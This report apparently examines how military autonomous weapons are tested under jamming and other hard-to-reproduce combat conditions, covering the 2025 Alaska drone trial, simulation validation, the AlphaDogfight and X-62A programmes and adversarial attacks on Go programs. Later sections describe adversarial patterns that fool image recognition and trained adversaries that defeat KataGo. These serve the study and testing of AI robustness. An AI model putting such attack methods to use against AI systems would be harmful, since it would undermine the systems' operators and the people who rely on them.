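Physically attacking a satellite in a test would leave debris that endangers other spacecraft, and a damaged satellite would be hard to repair. DOT&E wants stand-ins for enemy satellites in low, medium and geostationary orbit, and sensors to keep those orbits safe. Until it has them, testers have to rely heavily on simulators and on chambers that imitate space.

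Safety rules stop testers from flying target missiles directly at crewed ships, or close enough to make a self-defence test realistic. The US Navy therefore uses a remote-controlled decommissioned destroyer, which is nearing the end of its life and has no replacement yet. Torpedo crews usually set their unarmed weapons to pass above or below the target submarine, which leaves the final approach and the impact untested. In mock air battles, computers calculate who has been hit and remove them from the fight.

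A test range cannot reproduce the fear of death felt by crews who launch strike drones in combat. Under shelling, a crew may rush to enter coordinates or skip a check that they never skip on a range. Test planners can make crews tired and give them too little time, which probably produces some of the same mistakes, but they cannot ethically put them in mortal danger. More funding could not remove this limit, which is not on DOT&E's list of shortages.

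### The conditions side by side

The obstacles in this table come mainly from DOT&E's two chapters. Many entries in the last column are inferences about what an autonomous system would meet in war but not in the substitute test.

| Condition | Main obstacle | Usual substitute | What the substitute omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation | Law and physics: the signals can reach civilian aircraft; too few jammers | Brief jamming at a remote site; false signals in a chamber | Jamming that lasts all flight; an enemy who adjusts the false position |
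| Jamming of control links | Law; old equipment | Older jammers; switching the link off | Flickering links; jammers that follow the radio to new frequencies |
| Dense and agile signals | Missing equipment, cost and secrecy | A few emulators with fixed signals | Crowded frequencies; enemy equipment that reacts |
| Large drone swarms | Cost and safety; radio frequencies | A few real drones plus simulated ones | Real crowding in the air, on camera and on the radio |
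| Directed-energy weapons | Safety; no weapons like the enemy's | Beams aimed at parts in a chamber | Tracking in bad weather; flight with partial damage |
| Manoeuvring missiles and decoys | Cost and physics; missing copies of enemy designs | Simpler target missiles; American decoys | Late turns and steep dives; unfamiliar decoys |
| Attacks on live networks and satellites | Harm to services in use; debris; too few skilled attackers | Copied networks; simulators and chambers | Real users and traffic; often, whether the mission would survive |
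| Lethal fire and fear | Safety and ethics | Remote-controlled ships; weapons set to miss; simulated casualties | The last moments before impact; how frightened crews behave |

### Four days in Alaska

In late June 2025, DIU spent four days at a range near Fairbanks, Alaska, testing whether drones could find and hit targets while soldiers jammed them. Reporters watched, so the public record of this small trial is unusually frank. The main accounts are Albon's *Jammed and confused* (Defense News, 2025) and Stockman's *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any* (New York Times).

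The main project at the trial was Artemis, a search for cheap, long-range attack drones that could work under jamming and spoofing. Congress had provided about $16 million, and DIU took seven months to invite proposals, choose four companies from more than 100 applicants and sign contracts with them. Two of the companies, AV (formerly AeroVironment) and the startup Dragoon, were American. The other two were Ukrainian, each with an American software partner, and were testing in Ukraine. One had already met its test requirements, while the other was rebuilding after a Russian attack on its factory.

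AV therefore brought its Red Dragon drone and Dragoon brought its Sender. Both were supposed to recognise a target and crash into it without GPS or a human pilot. C4ISRNET reported that five companies took part in the wider event, some with radios rather than attack drones. It also reported that most were using their systems outside a laboratory for the first time.

The trial went badly at first. One of AV's drones failed to launch. On the second day, another repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and then crashed into a hillside, narrowly missing the soldiers operating the jammers. Another AV drone flew a long way and hit a target using GPS, but the company's prototype never hit a target after the soldiers blocked GPS. A company spokesman told Stockman that the prototype was an experimental variant and that the trial was a chance to collect data.

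Dragoon had engine trouble, then navigation problems. On the second day its drone flew past a target, crashed and caught fire. On the last day it recognised an M113 armoured personnel carrier and dived into it. The organisers counted this as a success, although they had meant the drone to hit a different vehicle. That is defensible for an early prototype, since the drone found and struck a kind of vehicle it had learned to recognise. Hitting the wrong vehicle would be a serious failure in an assessment of mission readiness.

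### Old jammers and a change of plan

The soldiers were from the Army's 11th Airborne Division, and much of their equipment was more than 20 years old, C4ISRNET reports. The Army had bought it to counter threats in Iraq and Afghanistan, not modern radios that can change frequency. Six tall jammers on a mountaintop and newer equipment that some soldiers carried in backpacks had hardly any effect, according to Stockman. Nobody tried the soldiers' gun-shaped drone jammer because, one man said, it had never worked.

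DIU had wanted to disrupt both the drones' navigation and their control links. When the soldiers' equipment proved poor at jamming the links, the trial shifted towards jamming satellite navigation, and results had improved by the end of the second day. Navigation satellites broadcast weak signals on fixed frequencies, so an old jammer can still block them, but it may never block a modern radio that keeps changing frequency. The soldiers also improved with practice, and by the fourth day they had found that a suitcase-sized box called a Magpie worked particularly well.

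The change saved part of the trial but narrowed it. The drones faced an attack that the jammers could carry out, which was not necessarily the one that mattered most. A reader told only that the drones flew "under electronic attack" would not know that the soldiers could do much less against control links than DIU had planned. A test report should therefore describe both the planned jamming and the jamming that reached the drones.

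### Why nobody could say what went wrong

Trent Emeneker, who managed the project for DIU, told Albon that it was too early to explain the failures. Without analysing the data, he could not separate the effects of jamming from those of software bugs.

For example, an observer on the ground could not tell from the crash alone why the drone hit the hillside. Jamming may have left it unable to determine its position, as intended. The backup navigation could also have contained an error that would have caused the same crash without jamming, or the image software might have failed to recognise the target.

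To tell these apart, engineers need a record of the signals that reached the drone, its estimated position, its camera footage and the software version it was running. They also need flights without jamming for comparison. The companies flew baseline flights on the first day, and AV's hit with GPS suggests that its drone could strike a target when navigation worked. That comparison is inconclusive because the companies were supposed to learn from each failure and return the next day with an improved system, and the soldiers were changing their methods too. A flight on Thursday might therefore differ from one on Tuesday in the drone, the jamming and the skill of both teams.

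This was reasonable for an early trial, which is meant to find and fix faults, but it makes the success rates nearly useless. For a firmer answer, testers would have to keep the software, route and target the same for a few flights, and turn the jammer on and off in an order that the drone team does not know.

Larger programmes have the same problem. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E found that ranges lacked instruments to record the many radio signals in a test, so testers often could not establish why a system had performed poorly. Without these recordings, engineers may not know what to fix.

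### What a pass would have proved

In Alaska, the drones struggled even against weak, ageing jammers. Some failures, such as Dragoon's engine trouble, had nothing to do with jamming, but a drone that can't fly reliably is not ready for combat, whatever the cause. The poor results mattered because no military service had agreed to buy Artemis drones, and DIU had hoped a good performance would help persuade one.

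Second, success would not have shown much either. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a drone can withstand modern jamming. A drone with this ability passes 95% of trials against any jammer, while one without it passes 80% against an old jammer but only 10% against a modern one. A single pass against the old jammer should raise the buyer's estimate to just 54%, whereas a pass against the modern jammer should raise it to 90%.

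With the same invented numbers, a failure against the old jammer would lower the estimate to 20%. A weak stand-in is therefore better for identifying bad drones than for confirming good ones. But if engineers later trace the failure to a loose engine part, the buyer has learned almost nothing about jamming.

One radio performed impressively against jamming in a test in Alaska. Neros, a Californian startup with an office in Ukraine, was testing it on a small drone called the Archer, which the company's chief executive flew by hand. The drone hovered about 10 feet above soldiers' heads, and the radio changed frequency whenever they tried to jam it. But the soldiers' equipment could not follow the radio from one frequency to the next, as a modern jammer may be able to. Neros was also supplying thousands of drones to Ukraine, and records of how they performed there would be more informative than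 the Alaska test.

### Do remote sites solve the problem?

Emeneker had started looking for a site the previous summer. Ukraine was his first choice, but getting approval for an official Pentagon test there was not feasible. He told Stockman that the Alaskan range was the only place where the organisers could get permission to fly the drones while soldiers jammed them, though C4ISRNET describes Alaska as one of a few suitable places in the country. Alaska has few towns to disturb, and nearly 21 hours of daylight in late June allowed long working days.

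A remote site helps with the legal obstacle but, as the trial showed, doesn't solve the problem of old equipment. It can also introduce new differences between test and mission conditions. The strike drone's mission runs from November to March, and a camera that works in bright Alaskan summer light may fail on a dark winter afternoon.

DIU also set up a group in 2025 to find more sites and identify rules that could be simpler in remote places. Will Ryan, one of its leaders, asked whether restrictions that make sense near New York City need to apply equally in the Alaskan wilderness. The question is reasonable, but airliners over Alaska rely on navigation just as much.

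### The Army opens its ranges

The US Army announced a more ambitious remedy in June 2026. CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing* reported on 23 June that Dan Driscoll, then Army Secretary, wanted to bring electronic jamming to ranges where companies and soldiers could work together. The Army planned to have at least two such ranges in the United States within four to six weeks, and another abroad for "much more aggressive testing".

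The ranges opened on 7 August, three days after the end of that window. According to the U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026), companies could now apply to use four American sites and one in Morocco, even if they had never had a government contract. Military Times' *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (2026) reports that the permitted tests vary by site. Dugway Proving Ground in Utah offers tests of long-range weapons, while West Cibola in Arizona accepted only drone and counter-drone work at first.

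The Army's announcement mentioned a jamming event at only one American site, Camp Grayling in Michigan. It was planned for the week of 13 September and meant to imitate conditions in Ukraine. By 17 November, Major General Patrick Gaydon, who leads the Army's test command, had described one event there in which 17 transmitters simulated the enemy and companies could adjust their systems and try again. MeriTalk's *Army's Permissive Test Ranges Aim to Speed Industry Testing and Fielding* reports that specialist Air Force and Army units help supply the jamming. ExecutiveGov's *Army Range Access Effort Draws More Than 120 Companies* adds that the event covered GPS and data links, and that the Army plans three more next year.

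This is an improvement on the ageing jammers in Alaska, at least in the number of signals. Neither outlet gives the age of the 17 transmitters or says whether they changed their behaviour in response to the drones. If they followed a fixed plan, Camp Grayling has come closer to reproducing dense signals but not agile ones.

In October the Army added two Indiana sites to its drone testing initiative. One of them, Muscatatuck, has 1,000 acres of rearrangeable urban buildings for testing navigation and tracking, according to MeriTalk's *Army Expands Drone Testing Initiative to Indiana National Guard Sites*. Testing there could expose problems that an open field would not, such as a drone losing satellite signals between buildings.

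### How long companies wait

Before the change, companies reportedly waited 12 to 18 months for an Army range. *US Army Unveils Plans to Allow Industry Testing of Weapons* (Bennet, 2026) attributes the delay to domestic policy restrictions. In DefenseScoop's *Army attempting to cut tech-testing wait times down to 30 days* (2026), Driscoll cited feedback from companies and said it can "sometimes" take this long, so the figure may describe the longer waits rather than the average.

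The Army's new goal is a wait of 30 days, and in November it reported an average of 33. By then 15 companies had completed tests, 14 were ready to begin and another 93 were at earlier stages. Neither MeriTalk nor ExecutiveGov explains whether the average includes the companies still waiting. If it doesn't, it will understate how long most applicants wait, because the quickest cases finish first. The scheme was only 102 days old on 17 November, so nobody could have waited longer than that. A fairer measure would be the share of all August applicants who had reached a range within 30 days.

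Some companies got access much faster than before. Covenant, a missile startup, had two weeks to prepare for its August launch in Morocco. But the Army does not guarantee a particular place or date, companies still have to pay, and safety rules still apply, especially for high-energy missile tests.

When the Army evaluates a test, it also aims to send the company its first comments within two weeks, according to MeriTalk, with documents that describe the test conditions and confirm that the company took part. These documents may prove as valuable as the shorter wait. A later buyer can compare them with the threat model if they record which signals reached the drone and when, but confirmation that the company took part would be of little use for that comparison.

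### The neighbours

Giving companies faster access to test ranges can reduce the public's access to the land. The Michigan National Guard announced that it would close about 21,600 acres at Camp Grayling from 7 to 22 November so that soldiers could try out drones from 17 companies, as part of a Pentagon buying programme called Drone Dominance. The closure included the opening of the deer-hunting season. Michigan Public's *Camp Grayling to test combat drones. Towns, hunters fear impact on area* (2026) reports that one family had camped there for the opening since 1930, and that a nearby lodge was expecting hunters from four other states.

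The Guard pointed out that the closure affected less than 0.3% of Michigan's public hunting land. But the dispute predates the closure. In 2022 and 2023, dozens of local governments opposed a plan to add 162,000 acres to the camp for activities including electronic warfare. The state refused the expansion, then agreed to let the Guard apply for permits for such activities on 52,000 acres. That agreement does not cover the land the Guard closed in November.

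Residents objected that the camp was for training, not weapons testing. The garrison commander, Colonel Lucas Lanczy, replied that "there's no testing going on". In his view, testing measures how far and how fast a drone flies under specific conditions and produces a report, whereas these soldiers would evaluate whether the drones met their needs in combat.

That distinction may help with the neighbours, but asking whether typical users can do their job with a weapon is close to the purpose of operational testing. The soldiers' opinions will be useful to whoever buys the drones, but they will be hard to use later as evidence that a drone is ready unless someone also records the weather, the jamming and the number of failures.

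## Choosing substitutes and checking how far to trust them

When the real jammer, missile or enemy pilot is unavailable, testers need a substitute, and the right one depends on what they want to learn. A wooden gun may be good enough to test whether the strike drone's image software recognises its target, but it can't show what a gun crew does when it hears a drone coming. Most programmes therefore use several kinds of substitute.

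| Substitute | What it preserves | What it loses | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical surrogate, such as an old jammer or a target drone | Real air, terrain, sensors and crew | Whatever the enemy's equipment does differently | The threat is simple to copy, or trouble may come from the surroundings |
| Signals injected into real equipment | The real receiver or computer, with its faults | The antenna or lens, and everything else in front of the point of entry | Law or safety rules forbid broadcasting the signal |
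| Hardware-in-the-loop | The real computer and its timing; exact repetition | Real movement, vibration and weather | Engineers need hundreds of runs with one change at a time |
| Full simulation | The logic of decisions, if it runs the real software | Anything the programmers left out | There are too many combinations to fly |
| Live and simulated forces together | Real crews and aircraft in a large battle | Physical contact with the simulated forces | The size of the battle matters more than close combat |

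Testers can also use a stand-in for their own machine. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense suggests moving software from a simulated aircraft to a small, cheap drone, then to a modified fighter, and only then to the aircraft it is meant for, so early crashes cost little. But a foam model aircraft turns and shakes differently from the final one, so testers have to repeat any test that depends on how the machine flies once the software is on the final aircraft.

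### Where the false signal goes in

A tester who can't broadcast a jamming signal can feed it into the drone's receiver by cable. The receiver then processes a real electrical signal, but the signal bypasses the antenna, so the test won't show whether the antenna is badly placed or very good at rejecting interference. Similarly, sending images straight to the drone's computer bypasses the lens, so the test leaves out the effects of glare and dirt.

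Jeremy Twaits, who works for the test equipment maker NI, writes in Mobility Engineering Tech that testing whether equipment can find the direction of a signal probably requires real sensors, because small physical differences affect the result. Simulation may be enough to test how the equipment reacts to an enemy's moves. For the strike drone, this would mean testing the antenna in a chamber or outdoors and simulating the choice between flying on and turning back. NI profits from laboratory testing, but the distinction is still sound.

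Recorded signals have the advantage of coming from the real world, but they can't respond to what the machine does, as Twaits points out about recorded drives in car testing. If the drone's software turns it left during a video of a straight approach, the video keeps going straight, and every picture after that is wrong. Recordings are fine for testing whether software recognises an object, but not for testing anything in which the drone's next move changes what it sees.

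A simulation avoids this by calculating each new picture from the drone's last action. It can also run faster than real time, though the Department of Defense warns that some autonomous software works properly only at normal speed. At that speed, 10,000 flights of 20 minutes would take 139 days one after another. Running 50 simulations at once would cut this to less than three days.

In an earlier annual report, DOT&E noted that hardware-in-the-loop laboratories could not inject the changing heat signatures of enemy threats directly into the equipment under test. Testing a drone with a heat-seeking sensor would therefore require a cruder substitute for those signatures in the laboratory, or a live target.

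Mixed tests put real aircraft and crews into the same battle as simulated ones. People in simulators control some of the simulated forces and software controls the rest. DOT&E wants better ways to send simulated threats to real aircraft and to calculate which of those aircraft a simulated weapon would have destroyed.

The simulated forces, like simulated swarms, don't appear on a drone's own camera. If the data link reports an interceptor ahead while the camera shows an empty sky, the software may treat the report as an error. Testers would then learn how the drone handles contradictory data, which is worth knowing, but not whether it can escape an interceptor. To test that, they would also have to add the interceptor to the camera picture, in the right place and at the right moment.

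### Equal power does not make an equal test

Suppose the enemy's jammer is 20 kilometres from the strike drone, and the test range has only a weak one. Radio waves spread out as they travel, so over open ground the power that reaches the drone falls with the square of the distance:

received power ∝ transmitted power ÷ distance²

At two kilometres, a tenth of the real jammer's distance, the range's jammer needs only a hundredth of the power if the antennas are similar. One watt then delivers as much power to the receiver as 100 watts would from 20 kilometres, and a test report could truthfully state that the received power is the same.

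The two cases differ as soon as the drone moves. Flying one kilometre towards the distant jammer raises the received power by about 11%, while flying one kilometre towards the near jammer quadruples it. Flying one kilometre sideways changes the direction of the distant jammer by about three degrees and the direction of the near one by about 27. The weak, near jammer can therefore be a harder test than the real threat for equipment that struggles with rapid changes.

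A single jammer can also be far too easy a test, because some receivers can cancel interference from several directions at once. Their antennas have several elements, which are small antennas side by side. A computer adjusts the strength and timing of each element's signal before adding the signals together, so that interference from particular directions cancels out. An antenna with four elements can do this for at most three directions.

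The limit comes from algebra. The computer adjusts four weights, one for each element. To cancel interference from one direction, it has to make the weighted sum of the four signals from that direction zero, which is one equation. It can satisfy three such equations and still let other signals through, but the only solution to four independent equations is to set every weight to zero, which blocks the satellite signals too.

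Replacing the one-watt jammer with four quarter-watt jammers at the same distance, but in four different directions, keeps the total power the same. The antenna can remove nearly all the interference from the single jammer, but with four it might remove the interference from only three and leave roughly a quarter of the original power. The exact amount depends on where the jammers are. If the receiver fails at a tenth of the original power, the drone passes the single-jammer test and fails the four-jammer test.

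A planner with a few weak jammers should therefore spread them out, and the test report should give their directions as well as their power. In a laboratory, engineers can recreate those directions without broadcasting anything by feeding each antenna element its own correctly timed signal. They must first measure how the antenna behaves mounted on the drone, because the wings and body can change what it receives.

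### Two ways to build a model

Simulating a jammer requires a model of what it does to the drone. This model can be a curve fitted to past results. Suppose crews have flown near a known jammer 60 times and usually lost satellite navigation within eight kilometres of it. A model fitted to those flights reproduces that pattern. It is quick to build, requires no knowledge of the jammer's design, and includes effects that nobody has explained.

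A physical model instead calculates how much of the jammer's power reaches the drone, how much the antenna lets through, and how much the receiver can tolerate. It takes longer to build, and someone has to know or guess these values.

The physical model and the fitted model give different answers when the enemy brings a jammer with four times the power. Doubling the distance cuts received power to a quarter, so the physical model predicts that the drone will lose navigation within 16 kilometres. The fitted model still predicts eight kilometres, because all its data came from the old jammer.

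But the physical model will also fail if its programmers considered only noise and the new jammer sends false signals instead. Its output may look more precise than a crude curve's, which makes the omission easier to miss.

Fitted models are most useful in conditions that crews have already met, especially if the enemy's design is secret. Physical models are better for new distances, powers and terrain. Many simulations need both, since physical models can describe how radio waves travel but not when a tired jammer crew will take a break.

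It is usually best to run the drone's real software rather than a model of it, as the Department of Defense recommends where practical. The developer may own the code and refuse to share it, so the buyer has to negotiate access, preferably in the original contract.

### Checking the model against real flights

Engineers distinguish three kinds of approval for a model. Verification checks that the programmers built the model they intended to build, so a model can pass it and still misrepresent the enemy. Validation checks that the model matches reality closely enough for a stated use. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the model for that use.

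Suppose the drone's testers want to simulate most of their flights under long jamming. They should first write down what the simulation is for, as a question with a definite answer. For example, will the drone, with software version 4.2, arrive within 100 metres of the right place after up to 20 minutes without satellite navigation? A goal like "model the drone's navigation" is too vague, because no result could show that the model had failed.

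Next, they choose the quantities that the answer depends on, such as the position error on arrival and the time the software takes to detect that it has lost the satellite signal. They also need to decide beforehand how much error they can accept, since being wrong by 10 metres may not matter but being wrong by 90 would.

The team then predicts the results of 12 real flights before anyone flies them. For each flight, the team writes down a range that should contain the position error 90% of the time, and gives the list to someone outside the project. Otherwise the team could easily adjust the model after seeing the results and call the improved match a validation. The team also can't use the same flights to tune the model and to test it.

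About 11 of the 12 results should fall within their ranges. If only six do, the model is almost certainly overconfident. If its ranges were right and the flights independent, six or fewer would fall within them only about once in 1,850 such tests.

A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model whose ranges contain only 78% of results in the long run would still get all 12 right about once in 20 attempts. The ranges also have to be narrow enough to be useful, since a team can always be right by predicting an error "between zero and five kilometres". Examining each miss helps too, because three misses on three windy days probably have the same cause.

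Finally, the team states the conditions under which the model holds, for instance for version 4.2, over farmland, with up to 20 minutes of jamming and winds of up to 10 metres per second. These limits can still be too broad because they may include untested combinations. If all the long flights took place on calm days, for example, nobody has tested long jamming in a strong wind.

Live flights are scarce, and the Department of Defense suggests using simulation to choose the ones testers would learn most from. Good candidates are those where two plausible models predict different outcomes. With the more powerful jammer, the fitted model predicts that the drone will keep its position at 12 kilometres, while the physical model predicts that it won't. Testers would learn more from a few flights at that distance than from dozens at two kilometres, where both models predict the same failure.

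### Two validated threats for a ship

Models of enemy equipment are much harder to validate than models of one's own. Testers can check a model of their own drone by flying the drone again. They can't run the enemy's newest jammer on demand, so they have to compare their model of it with intelligence recordings, captured parts and any other intelligence available.

This helps explain why recent US electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two validated threat models. Electronic warfare systems protect a ship partly by confusing the radar in an approaching missile, so whether they work depends on how that particular radar responds. DOT&E wants more validated models of both the missiles and the radars on the ships and aircraft that launch them.

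With two validated models, testers can make reasonably strong claims about two threats. For every other threat, they have to use a model that the agencies haven't validated, find a physical surrogate, or leave the threat out. An unvalidated model may be accurate, but nobody knows how far off it might be, so testers can't infer from a simulated success rate of 90% how often the system would succeed against the real missile.

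### The Joint Simulation Environment

The US Navy and Air Force are moving some of their testing to the Joint Simulation Environment, a shared, government-owned simulator. Pilots sit in cockpits and fight simulated battles in the newest US combat aircraft. The F-35 fighter went through trials there, at a naval air station in Maryland, before completing its initial operational testing in September 2023.

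The simulation still has large gaps. DOT&E wants more types of friendly and enemy aircraft, weapons and transmitters, enough to simulate the first night of a war against an equally advanced enemy. It also wants the simulation to include advanced cyberattacks on American forces. A simulated battle in which the enemy jams and shoots but never tampers with data could make a heavily networked force look safer than it is.

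Keeping the simulation up to date may be an even bigger problem. When the F-35's software changes, the simulated aircraft has to change too. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, dedicated operational tests of one software version, 30R08, began on real aircraft in September 2025. Engineers had started adding the matching model to the simulation in August 2024, but they did not expect formal accreditation until early in fiscal 2027 (which began in October 2026). The simulation would therefore be ready for official tests at least a year after the aircraft was.

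Problems with the aircraft partly caused the delay. The programme had planned three iterations of the 30R08 software and needed at least 13. A simulation team can avoid wasting work on copying versions that nobody will use by waiting for the last one, but then it starts late.

The programme also planned to fund only two more releases of the aircraft model after 30R08. DOT&E, which wants a release for every new set of capabilities, called the number under contract "unacceptable". If the updates stop, pilots could still fly impressive simulated missions, but the simulated aircraft would no longer match the one they would fly in combat.

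### From an image file to a real gun

Tests of learned components may also simulate the attack. In a digital attack on image recognition, testers change the pixels in an image file before the software reads it. An enemy standing beside a real gun usually can't do this. He has to print, paint or build something, and the drone's camera has to photograph it from the air.

A digital attack that always works in the laboratory may do nothing when an attacker prints the pattern and uses it in the field. Ink can't reproduce every colour on a screen, sunlight washes out contrast, and cloth folds. Detail also disappears with distance. A pattern that is 100 pixels wide in a camera's image from 50 metres is only 25 pixels wide from 200 metres.

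Digital tests can also understate the threat. They often allow only changes too small for a person to notice, but an enemy trying to protect a gun won't care whether the pattern on it looks odd.

A fair comparison tests the same pattern digitally and in print. Testers photograph the bare gun from a set of positions and add the pattern to those pictures. Then they print the pattern, attach it to the gun and photograph the gun again from the same positions. They should also repeat the test with a plain sheet of the same size, because covering part of the gun may be enough to hide it.

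Suppose the software misses the bare gun in five pictures out of 100, but misses it in 90 with the digital pattern, 40 with the printed one and 35 with the plain sheet. Without the plain sheet, testers would blame the printed pattern for 35 extra misses, when any sheet would have caused 30 of them. The drone's main problem would be with partly hidden guns, so training it to resist such patterns would hardly help.

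Ten pictures from each of ten flights would also be much better evidence than 100 frames from one flight, which share the same light and almost the same angle. The final decision matters more than any single picture. Software that follows an object over many frames may recover from a few misses, while software that acts on one frame may not.

Digital attacks are still useful because it takes little effort to search thousands of patterns for the few worth printing. They can also be realistic if the enemy might get into the computer or the link that carries the images.

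### A dogfight with perfect information

The AlphaDogfight Trials, run for DARPA in 2019 and 2020, show how much an idealised opponent can hide. Eight teams built AI pilots, or agents, for close-range combat between simulated F-16 fighters. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest from the organisers' side. The organisers supplied practice opponents ranging from "Zombie", which flew straight and level like a cruise missile, to an agent that had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. In the final, the winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, five fights to none.

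Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), whose agent came second in the trials, report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that the simulator gave each agent the other aircraft's position, velocity, orientation and remaining health, all without sensor noise. The agents therefore did not have to find their opponents. A real pilot has to keep turning his head to follow an opponent, sometimes loses sight of the other aircraft, and can't read off its remaining health.

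Banger's headset was meant to show him the same information the agent received, including the health bars, so the contest was fairer than it might sound. But a computer can do more with exact numbers than a person. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* noted that perfect information let the agent exploit its very precise control of the aircraft.

The simulated gun rewarded this precision because an aircraft did damage only when its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose. The rate of damage fell steadily with distance, from one unit per second at 500 feet to zero at 3,000. Damage was automatic under these conditions, so agents didn't have to learn when to fire, and the simulation didn't model the bullets' flight.

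At 2,000 feet, the edge of that cone is only 35 feet from its centre. An opponent who crosses in front at 400 miles per hour covers 59 feet in a tenth of a second. An agent whose information was a tenth of a second old would therefore miss if it aimed at the reported position. It could learn to aim ahead, but that would be difficult against an opponent turning hard. The contest did not show how well the winning agent would shoot with ordinary sensors.

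Other simplifications affected the human. Training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take some head-on gunshots, and both aircraft routinely broke these limits. Banger thought the agent had exploited habits that the rules had given him. He also sat in an ordinary chair and felt none of the g-forces of a hard turn, which presumably made the fight easier for him. Unlike the agent, he could learn from one fight to the next. In the fifth fight he changed tactics and survived longer, but still lost.

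DeMay and colleagues themselves call the perfect information unrealistic. It did not undermine the original purpose, which was to find out whether AI could learn the basic manoeuvres at all. The 5–0 score is good evidence that it could, but a buyer can learn little from it about combat against an enemy who is hard to see.

### The same problem in a real aircraft

DARPA then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly while a safety pilot sits on board. Agents from four organisations flew it in December 2022. The opponents and weapons were still simulated, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The flights had no major problems, but some results differed from those in the simulator. The programme had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved at least a year.

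In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The opponent was now real, but it was cooperating with the X-62A. The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge for AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track of Enemies* reports that equipment on both aircraft formed a data link that gave the X-62A the F-16's position and movement.

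An enemy would not send this information, and officials described its quality slightly differently. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, stressed that it contained some noise and was less clean than simulator data. Colonel James Valpiani, head of the Air Force's test pilot school, called it "perfect state data".

Valpiani started this way to isolate one variable at a time. With the opponent's position supplied, engineers could study how the real aircraft differed from the simulated one without also worrying about faulty sensors. That separation was missing in Alaska, where nobody could tell jamming from software bugs. Valpiani would not say who won the dogfight, citing national security.

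The software was also changing quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the flights can't simply be added together as evidence about one system.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, listed real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A work still lacked. The work has since used a real sensor. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards an airborne target. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the sensor pod, reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target over eight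 flights, apparently in the same series of tests.

| Test | Aircraft | Opponent | How the agent knew where the opponent was |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight final, August 2020 | Simulated | Human in a simulator | Exact data from the simulator |
| First X-62A agent flights, December 2022 | Real | Simulated | Data from a simulation |
| X-62A dogfight, September 2023 | Real | Real F-16 with a pilot | Data link from the F-16 |
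| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | Real | Real airborne target | Infrared sensor on the X-62A |

In the infrared flights, the target no longer had to report its own position, which removed a major simplification. But flying towards an aircraft ahead is different from fighting one that may be above or behind. The War Zone had already noted that a nose radar covers only a cone ahead of the aircraft, and that flat camera images don't directly give an opponent's distance or closing speed. The next upgrade includes a radar, which should help with distance but not with an opponent outside its view.

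The 27 intercepts are also a count, not a success rate. To judge how far the result applies to combat, a buyer would need to know how many intercepts the agents attempted, and whether the target turned away, released decoys or flew straight on like Zombie.

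## Testing against an opponent who adapts

An agent that can intercept a target flying straight ahead may still lose one whose pilot sees the agent approaching and turns away. If the turn works, other pilots will learn to turn earlier. Most tests leave out this learning. Testers write a list of attacks, run the system through all of them and report how many it withstood.

The worst result on such a list can never be worse than the worst an enemy could cause, and is usually better. Let *s(a)* be the system's success rate under attack *a*, *L* the attacks on the list and *A* everything the enemy is able to do. Since *L* is part of *A*:

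lowest *s(a)* in *L* ≥ lowest *s(a)* in *A*

An enemy who learns from each attempt moves towards the attacks that work best, so a system's average result over a list of test attacks can make it look safer than it is. The average can also make the system look worse than it is if the list is full of exotic attacks that nobody would bother to mount.

The list also loses value once developers start working from it. Suppose the strike drone attacks six of ten wooden decoys. Its engineers add photographs of those decoys to the training images, and the retrained drone attacks only one. The software may have learned to tell wood from steel, or it may just recognise those ten decoys. Only a test with a new decoy would show which, and the difference matters because the enemy will build new decoys.

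An enemy also benefits from persistence. If each new idea for a decoy has an independent 5% chance of fooling the drone, an enemy who tries ten ideas has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that works. If he tries 40 over a winter, the chance rises to 87%, and once he finds one he only has to copy it.

### How a poor player beat the best Go program

The clearest measurements come from the board game Go. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats, and used the copy to predict KataGo's replies.

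An early version of the adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon under one set of scoring rules, which some Go players dismissed as a technicality. A later version, whose attack was harder to dismiss, induced KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the adversary.

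People could also learn the trick. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Testing against any set of strong opponents would have missed the weakness, because they don't play this way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had already added ring positions to its training, but a newly trained adversary beat the updated program in 91% of games. The researchers also retrained KataGo repeatedly, each time against a new adversary. The retrained program coped with the adversaries it had trained against, but a new one beat it in 81% of games. They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and it lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

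The retrained program is the most instructive of these for a test planner. The same program would have passed a test against the old attackers and failed one against a new attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were still variations on the ring, so the defenders had not fixed even the weakness they knew about.

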